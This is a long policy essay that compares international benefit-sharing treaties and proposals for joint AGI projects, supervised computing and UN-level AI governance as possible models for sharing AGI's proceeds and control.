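A state whose site produces $1 billion of oil a year would owe nothing for the first five years and $10 million in year six. The payment would then rise by $10 million a year until it reached $70 million in year twelve, and stay there. Over 20 years the state would pay $840 million, or 4.2% of the value of the site's output. It pays through the Seabed Authority, which must take into account the needs of developing countries, especially the poorest and the landlocked, when it distributes the money. A developing country that imports more of a mineral than it exports is exempt from paying on that mineral.

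Nobody has paid anything under Article 82 because nobody has produced oil or minerals that far offshore. Canada expects its Bay du Nord oil project, off Newfoundland, to be the first in the world to trigger payments. Provincial officials say these could total C$1 billion, and the federal government has agreed to cover them, according to Castanet's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees*. Environmental groups complain that this subsidises Equinor and BP, the companies behind the project. Article 82 leaves the choice to Canada because it requires states to pay but does not specify who bears the cost domestically. An AI treaty on the same model could leave taxpayers to cover payments triggered by a developer's success.

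The formula would need two changes for AI. Frontier models go out of date within a year or two, so if each new model had a five-year exemption, developers would never pay. Negotiators would have to give each company a single exemption period instead. They would also have to decide what to base payments on. The value of output is much harder to disguise than profit, which the Windfall Clause uses, but a levy on output would take money even from developers operating at a loss.

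### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", to be carried out for the benefit of all countries. It also forbids states to claim territory on the Moon or other celestial bodies. More than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Joining was easy partly because the treaty has no fund or formula for sharing benefits, and no body that could decide whether a country has shared enough.

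The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and obliging its parties to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. That regime would share the benefits equitably, considering both the needs of developing countries and the efforts of those that explored the Moon. Fewer than 20 states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. A government that ratified the agreement would be accepting rules that nobody had yet written, and Part XI was at the time a discouraging example of what those rules might contain.

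Since 2015, American law has gone the other way and let American companies own what they extract in space. The United States also leads the Artemis Accords, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* describes as non-binding agreements between national agencies. Under the accords, extracting resources doesn't in itself count as claiming territory. More than 50 countries have signed them, far more than ever joined the Moon Agreement. There is no lunar income to share so far.

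### Ocean life and pandemics

The high-seas biodiversity treaty of 2023, in force since January 2026, covers genetic information from marine life, which is a resource closer to AI. A company might sequence the genes of a seabed microbe and develop a profitable enzyme without collecting more samples. The information is then worth more than the physical sample, and others can copy it without using it up.

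During the negotiations, developing countries wanted these genetic resources treated as common heritage, while several rich countries wanted the freedom of the high seas to apply. The treaty lists both principles. Researchers must make samples and genetic data available, and developed countries must pay into a fund. For now, each developed country owes the fund half of what it contributes to the treaty's budget. If Germany contributed $1 million to the budget, it would pay another $500,000 into the fund, however much German companies earned from marine genes. No contribution is due until the parties adopt a budget, and they can later replace this formula with payments based on sales. The United States took part in the negotiations and signed the treaty but hasn't ratified it.

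Under the Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return for access to these, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, withdrew from the negotiations.

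The agreement can't open for signature until members finish the annex that sets out how this exchange works. They missed their target of May 2026. On November 13 they were still negotiating and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody can hold an anonymous user to a promise of vaccines. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and which pathogens the annex should cover.

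An older, narrower scheme for sharing flu samples has brought in small but regular payments, which none of the treaties discussed here has done. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO in 2007 because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on an influenza framework under which manufacturers that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories together pay about $28 million a year. The manufacturers also sign binding contracts to supply some vaccines or other products in a pandemic, although the framework itself isn't binding.

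| Treaty | What states must share | How much | Main absentees | Paid by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS Part XI, revised 1994 | Income from seabed mining | Not settled | United States | Nothing; no commercial mining |
| UNCLOS Article 82 | Value of output on the outer shelf | 0%, rising to 7% | United States | Nothing; no production |
| Outer Space Treaty | Unspecified benefits of space | No formula | No major space power | No payments required |
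| Moon Agreement | Benefits of lunar resources | Left to a future regime | United States, Russia, China | Nothing; no mining |
| High-seas biodiversity treaty | Samples, data and money | Half of each developed party's budget contribution, for now | United States | Depends on the first budget |
| Pandemic Agreement | Vaccines, medicines and tests | Target of 20% of output in a pandemic | United States | Nothing; not in force |

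### Whether AGI could be common heritage

The idea that knowledge belongs to everyone is older than the law of the seabed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. His view helped produce a right to share in the benefits of science, but states never made science common property.

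In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, Tzimas applies the idea of a global commons to AGI and superintelligence. He also thinks AI's growing autonomy could lead to legal personhood. The two positions seem hard to reconcile for the same system, because a legal person can own property and could hardly be a resource that belongs to humanity.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* makes a more modest proposal to free basic AI components from intellectual property rights, perhaps through open licences. This would avoid taking anyone's finished model. But developers have already published many of the basic methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Poorer countries mainly lack chips, electricity and the best trained weights, which open licences for basic components would not provide.

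Any broader claim has to address territory and ownership. When states declared the seabed common heritage, it lay outside their territory and no company had a mine there, so they gave up possible future gains rather than existing property. A model on a server in Oregon is private property under American jurisdiction. To treat it as common heritage, the United States would have to surrender some authority over its own territory and probably compensate the owner. The objection about discouraging investment is also stronger here, because a model exists only if somebody pays to train it, whereas seabed nodules exist without any investment.

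AI is easier to share than nodules in one respect, because Kenya and Canada can both use copies of the same model but can't both use the same kilogram of nickel. They would still compete for the chips to run the model, and its developer would lose sales if the copies were free.

Training data is the best argument for a common claim to AI's benefits. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) argues more broadly that everyone should benefit equally because AI builds on earlier human work, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that AI builds on such work. The argument from training data is more precise, because developers copied text by people in nearly every country, usually without asking or paying them, and the models would not work without it.

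Critics can answer that learning from a text has never entitled its author to a share of the reader's income. Where the law does give authors a claim, it belongs to them individually. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay copyright holders $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated copies, so a farmer in Malawi who had never published a book had no claim to the money.

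Paying countries in proportion to the text they contribute would also favour the wrong ones. English accounts for more than two-fifths of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use, and Chichewa for a tiny fraction, so the United States and Britain would do very well and Malawi would get almost nothing. A supporter could reply that the data justifies a collective claim and that the proceeds should be divided by need, as they largely are under Part XI. Malawi's share would then rest on fairness rather than contribution.

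The claim may weaken as developers train models on other models' output, or on the results of the models' own attempts at a task. Developers could argue that such a system owes less to the public, though its initial ability to read and reason would still come largely from human writing.

Bargaining power matters as much as the moral argument. Indonesia could withhold virus samples that the WHO needed, but countries can't withhold most of the public internet from AI developers, who have already copied it. The biodiversity treaty suggests a partial solution, because it also covers future use of samples and genetic data collected before it came into force, unless a party opts out. An AI treaty could similarly cover income from old training data. Countries could also control new data, such as hospital records, and charge for access through contracts like those for influenza.

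### What lasted and what drove powerful states away

The United States refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because its seabed mining terms took control from companies and leading states. The terms forced companies to sell technology, limited production, and let a majority change the rules without those states' consent. A treaty that ordered OpenAI or DeepSeek to hand over model weights would raise the same objections more strongly, because weights are easier to copy than mining equipment and the US and Chinese governments see them as a matter of national security.

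Milder terms have survived. Article 82's percentage has stood since 1982, and the 1994 compromise on technology and voting satisfied nearly every industrialised country, though not the United States. But neither has been tested by a large payment. Rich states accepted the 1994 terms when mining seemed decades away, and the United States chose to issue its own licences once the minerals looked valuable. An early agreement on AGI would be easier to reach, but the leading states would have the strongest reason to leave when the sums became large.

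The seabed rules give members some leverage over a state that stays out. Article 137 bars members from recognising rights to minerals mined outside the system, so a company with only an American licence might struggle to sell its nodules to a smelter in Japan. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to buy from developers that didn't contribute. That would be a serious threat if the EU, India and Japan all joined and could manage without those developers' models.

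## Sharing control: joint AGI projects and supervised computing power

The treaties on the seabed, ocean life and pandemics mostly promise poorer countries money or goods, which don't give them a say in decisions. Suppose an AGI project pays Kenya $1 billion a year from its proceeds. The money wouldn't let Kenya stop the project from releasing a model that helps criminals rob Kenyan banks, or from ending the payments. Kenya would need enough voting power in the project to block those decisions.

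States could share control in three main ways. Several governments could build AGI in a joint project. Middle powers could pool their resources in a research consortium like CERN. Or states could put the most powerful chips in data centres under international supervision.

### One multinational project

The most concrete plan for a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note whose author expects many details to be wrong. A few democracies would first agree on terms among themselves and then negotiate with the United States. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which play essential roles in the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes China will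 join later.

Other countries and large companies could then buy shares. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. It would own the resulting models.

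Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic goals, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. In Forethought's summary, these decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

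The omission could let the United States take even major decisions alone. If companies bought all of the last 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the country would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%.

Members could buy the best chips and would receive profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet, the right to trade in AI products, and part of the 10%. In return, they would have to agree not to conduct large training runs or attack members' networks. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with everyone else.

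If all 193 UN members qualified for the 10%, India would own about 0.9% of the project and Tuvalu less than 0.03%. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy shares to get one. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would receive only proceeds.

### Why Forethought prefers democracies to the UN

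Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a UN-led project, and fears that the project would stall in the Security Council or make concessions to authoritarian governments. It concedes that the project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war.

*AGI and World Government* considers how many people would be represented if the project ended up ruling the world. Replacing a single ruler with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding from a coalition of democracies to all eight billion people multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought concludes that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including every country. That seems right, but it is a weak reason to leave most countries out. The nine founding countries have less than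 a tenth of the world's population, and giving 300 million Americans a vote does not protect Nigerians who have none.

Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Forethought worries that a global democracy might therefore turn authoritarian. But people were answering about their own countries, and governments would cast the votes in a UN-led project.

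The voting weights would be fixed because a country with AGI might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. If every person had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. Forethought rejects one vote per country as well, since about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but they could become very unfair as populations change.

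A single project would also concentrate power. A hospital that dislikes OpenAI's model can now buy one from Anthropic, but under this plan only one developer could legally build the most advanced systems. Forethought counts this among its main doubts, but replies that several governments would watch one another, and that a project with no close rival would be free to slow down when its models became dangerous. Members would also forbid the AI to be loyal to any single country or person. However, these checks apply to major decisions, and the United States would control the others, probably including budgets.

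States outside the project might see it as a threat to their sovereignty. China would have to stop training frontier models or lose its AI trade with every member, while its main rival built superintelligence. Forethought proposes to address this by making non-members better off and giving them guarantees. Members would promise to give non-members a fair share of resources that become valuable, and not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

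The first promise largely repeats existing law. The members would also decide, by a two-thirds vote, which countries are in good standing, so the governments China fears could vote to take away its guarantees. The guarantees would be more credible if an independent arbitrator decided which countries are in good standing.

### A research consortium on the model of CERN

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" without the United States and China. Bridge powers are countries with strong AI researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up alone. CERN began in 1954 for a similar reason, when European countries that couldn't each afford a large accelerator agreed to build one together.

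The partners would first pool their existing and planned computing centres and recruit leading researchers. They would share the high cost of cleaning and labelling data, which AI companies now pay separately. Most research would happen at a few core sites, with other work spread among the members. Each country could contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and would receive a licence to use the models. Its rights might equal everyone else's or depend on how much it contributed.

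The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The *Blueprint* projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. A dozen rich countries could afford that together, but the estimate may be much too low. Abecassis and colleagues mention that the head of Anthropic expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A frontier developer also needs many experiments in addition to the final run.

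The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a European project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The project would therefore depend on American export licences, much as national programmes do.

Recruitment is uncertain too. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who has worked at Google for ten years, so it doesn't measure how many would move. The consortium might attract some of them with its promise of responsible development, especially if it paid well.

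CERN gives each member state one vote, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. CERN does no military work and makes its results public. The *Blueprint* proposes similar shared funding without the same openness. Partners would be expected to keep industrial secrets, and their models would ideally strengthen members' armed forces. The *Blueprint* recommends managers who can act quickly under the members' oversight, but it doesn't propose a voting rule. Giving each member one vote might be hard to sustain in an AGI project, because a country that had paid a fifth of the cost would probably object if several small contributors outvoted it on military use.

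People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different plans. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* starts from the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* applies the phrase to a decentralised network that pools computing power, data and staff for particular projects. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* instead proposes a joint company between governments and private firms, which could sell products as Airbus does.

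Any of these projects would become harder to protect from spies as it grew. If each site holding the model's weights had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft across 20 sites would be about 33%. The *Blueprint*'s small number of core sites would help, as would its membership levels, which would let founders see more than research partners. But a partner that can't examine the model has less control over it.

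### Data centres under international supervision

In the third design, states would control the chips and let existing developers continue their work. They would first count the most powerful chips and move them into a limited number of data centres. International inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and every country in the treaty would have the same right to use them.

For *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the Millennium Project asked an international panel about this idea in late 2023. Of the 180 people who answered, 42% expected it to be highly or very highly effective, while 36% rated its effectiveness low or very low. It ranked fourth of five models by the share of high or very high ratings. The top model, a body of governments, companies and others assisted by narrow AI systems, received such ratings from 51%. Participants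 chose which questions to answer, so these differences are too small to mean much.

One respondent feared that a country outside the treaty could build unregulated AGI. Another warned that the centres would attract hackers and that developers would lose the profits that pay for research. A third argued that anyone with a powerful gaming computer can develop AI. That is true of small models, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

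Negotiators would have to define equal access. As with money, they would have to choose between equal shares per country and equal shares per person. If the centres held one million chips and 100 countries joined, Tuvalu would get 10,000 chips under the first rule and about two under the second. The treaty could instead charge everyone the same price, but then rich countries would buy most of the computing time.

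The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would supervise chips to prevent the development of superintelligence. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. OpenAI used roughly 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4, and Forethought's threshold is 1,000 times that limit. All parties would accept the same limits, but the chips would stay in their own countries, so the parties would not get equal computing power.

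Supervision also can't stop a host government from sending soldiers to seize a data centre. American officials faced the same problem with nuclear plants in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant, and license and inspect safer activities. The plan drew on an earlier American report, which suggested spreading the dangerous plants among many countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. Baruch added punishments for violators and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto these punishments.

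The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before it accepted such a system. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, because Western countries would have had a majority in the new authority. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and in July the United States tested two more at Bikini Atoll.

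In December 1946, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the plan. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded, since Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever Washington proposed.

Under Forethought's proposal, China would similarly stop training its best models while the American-led project continued. To avoid this imbalance, the United States and China could move in small, simultaneous steps. For example, each could put 50,000 chips under supervision every month and stop if the other stopped. But the side with fewer chips might still refuse if the process left the other side with a large lead.

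### Intelsat

Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. The United States had a long lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone, but it created a consortium with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements with the United States in August 1964, only two years after Congress passed the necessary law. By 1969 the system reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

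Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Votes and investment both depended on how much each country used the system, or at first on estimates from its international telephone traffic. The American share changed considerably:

| Date | American share | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | About 61% of votes | Important decisions needed American votes plus 12.5% |
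| 1964 to 1973 | Never below about 50.5% | New members could hold at most 17% in total |
| From 1973 | At most 40% of votes | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | As in 1973 |

Forethought puts the first figure at 60.1%, but that doesn't fit the other figures. If new members took 17% and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, 60.1% would fall to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum. Histories of Intelsat usually give 61%, which would fall to 50.6%.

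The allies had some influence even in the first years. On important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, another 8.5% was enough to approve budgets, contracts and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

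The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, capped each governor's voting share at 40% and divided any excess equally among the other governors on the board. A 40% share can normally block a two-thirds vote, but an Intelsat decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their voting shares. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to stop a decision. Each country had one vote in Intelsat's assembly, but the board ran the satellites.

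The American share kept falling as other countries used the system more. In 1996 it was 19%, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, which was still the largest share. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables had weakened the case for a shared system.

AGI would be harder to share than communications satellites. Armed forces built their own satellite systems for classified messages, and Intelsat's 1971 agreement barred it from providing specialised services for military purposes. Members of an AGI project couldn't separate civilian and military uses as easily, because a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army.

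### How voting shares become power

A country's influence depends on which decisions it can pass or block, and its share of the votes can be a poor guide to that. Suppose five members divide the votes as follows. The second column applies Intelsat's 40% cap, which takes 12 percentage points from A and gives 3 to each of the other four.

| Member | Without a cap | With a 40% cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 40% |
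| B | 18% | 21% |
| C | 14% | 17% |
| D | 10% | 13% |
| E | 6% | 9% |

Under a simple majority without the cap, A decides everything, even though the other four own 48% of the project. With the cap, A needs B, C or D to reach more than half. If B, C and D agree, they can pass a decision against A with 51%.

Under a two-thirds rule, a decision needs at least 66.7%. Without the cap, A can pass it with B (70%) or with any two of the others, but not with C alone (66%). With the cap, A needs either B and one other member, or C and D.

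| Rule | Whom A needs, without a cap | Whom A needs, with the cap | Can the others pass a decision without A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Nobody | B, C or D | Only with the cap |
| Two-thirds | B, or any two of C, D and E | B and one other, or C and D | No |

The cap matters most for ordinary decisions, because A keeps its veto under the two-thirds rule either way. The smaller members can also block A under that rule. This takes B and two others without the cap, but with the cap B needs only C or D.

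Forethought's project would resemble the version without a cap. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone but would need allies for major ones. A smaller country would gain more from an Intelsat-style cap than from a slightly larger share of the votes. But the United States would be less likely to join if it could be outvoted on ordinary decisions.

### Whether the leading state could leave with the technology

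Votes matter little if the strongest member can take the model and leave, so Forethought proposes safeguards against this. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders to agree.

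These measures would make a sudden takeover harder, but the United States would have ways around them. Its engineers could try to disconnect the switches in American data centres. Unless new methods make it unnecessary, computers also have to decrypt the weights to run the model, which gives the host country a chance to copy them. The American staff of the company that built the model would know how to build another. Forethought admitted in 2025 that it was an open question whether members could enforce their agreement against a country that had gained a decisive advantage.

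A time-limited mandate is meant to keep the early terms from becoming permanent. Under Forethought's draft, members would agree on lasting arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members agreed on lasting arrangements, and the United States gave up its majority in the process. But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it accepted weaker terms later in return for early control.

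The American lead might grow with AGI. The draft makes treaty amendments a major decision, so the United States could veto new terms with its 52% share, and the draft has no provision for the deadline passing without agreement. A firmer version would automatically reduce the largest member's share on a fixed date, or end the project's right to train new models until the members had agreed. Either would give the United States a reason to negotiate, if the other members could still shut the project down.

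## Who writes the rules: the United Nations, new agencies and smaller groups

Voting shares matter only after states agree who belongs to an institution and what it may decide, and they have agreed on neither for AI. By the end of 2026, governments were discussing rules at the United Nations, in a new organisation led by China and in several smaller groups. The UN Security Council is the only body that could bind every state, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

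### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews the evidence every year and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can make rules.

The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, says an independent review chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Assembly approved the members overwhelmingly in February 2026, over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on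 impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, published in July. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It also described the gap between countries as a gap in influence over how AI develops, which better access to finished systems would not close. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That makes the panel harder to accuse of bias, but it leaves the choice of rules to governments that disagree.

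The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 from 163 countries. Companies, academics and campaigners attended alongside governments. They had already sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

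The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in electronic infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
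- Everyone involved must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together.

The summary is not binding. It records what two ambassadors observed, so a government that objects to a sentence can say it never agreed to it.

The third point looks less settled in the governments' own statements. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, never mentions human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye's and Japan's statements don't either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. An omission from one speech doesn't prove opposition, and most members of the Group of 77 have ratified the main human rights treaties. But it suggests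 that a treaty built around human rights would start with European support and have to win over much of the developing world.

According to the EJIL: Talk! post, the Dialogue is most likely to produce commitments on access to AI. The post found very little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace and security. The Dialogue would be an awkward choice because it covers only civilian AI.

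The Global Dialogue on AI Governance may not last long. The panel has a three-year term, but Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. Six months before the Geneva meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. It recommended that the first two meetings produce, among other things, a paper on how existing institutions could fit together. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised after the Geneva meeting, some participants found the talks abstract, though several saw them as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

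### What governments asked for in September 2026

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 194 statements in total, so about two-thirds of speakers mentioned AI. They agreed much more on its importance than on what to do about it.

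*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of governments outside the West and China. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made the most ambitious request, for a UN convention on AI. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", but didn't ask for a particular treaty.

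Other governments worried more about missing out. Nigeria said in its statement, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", though it accepted that AI could be used to wage war. President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulating in advance and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. Both countries resist rules that put risk first, Nigeria because it wants to catch up and Argentina because Milei objects to government control of innovation in general.

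Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model more powerful than today's best, Pakistan could keep developing AI for years before reaching that limit. But if they enforced the limit by restricting chip sales, Pakistan might never get near it, and the two countries would keep their lead in the name of safety.

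The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked AI to their minerals. Congo produces most of the world's cobalt and might use that supply to bargain. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, so withholding it would hurt carmakers much more than AI developers.

The United States rejected the idea of global rules. President Trump has called AI risks a "hoax", The Straits Times reports, and compared people who fear AI to people who fear climate change. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the Security Council on September 23 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position allows talks and specific agreements, but not an institution with authority over American companies.

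That meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, so the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace. If the Council accepted this argument, it would have the legal basis for binding decisions under Chapter VII. It made no such decision that day, and the American position makes one unlikely.

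### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. ThePrint's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38.

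The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is supposed to widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would let it inspect a developer or order a member to stop a training run. Standards can still be powerful. For example, if 38 countries required hospital software to meet a standard written in Shanghai, Chinese suppliers would probably meet it first.

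In November, China became the first founding member to ratify the signed agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on November 26, but that may only be the date of the Russian decree accepting it.

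Members have already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is under American sanctions and can't legally buy the best American chips, so it has an obvious reason to join. Brazil and Indonesia can deal with both the United States and China, and membership is an easy way for them to keep their options open.

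At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. WAICO gives poorer countries seats they lack in groups led by rich ones, but their influence there will depend on its voting rules and on who funds it. Without the United States, it can't govern the American companies that lead in frontier AI.

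### Smaller groups

On September 21, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI models. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposed exploring an international institution. Norway's government said that 22 leaders supported the call at its launch. The call is a political statement that does not bind even its supporters, but it is more specific than anything the Dialogue produced.

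The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration after a summit in June, including the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of rapid growth in AI. So although the United States objects to global governance, it is willing to work with other governments as long as it chooses the subject and the partners.

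The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with its leaders in June. The leaders adopted declarations that included political promises about children's safety online. In Geneva, the UN's telecommunications agency opened a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Estonia and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. An opinion piece carried by Singapore Law Watch accepts that governments should hear these companies but says they should not let them set the terms.

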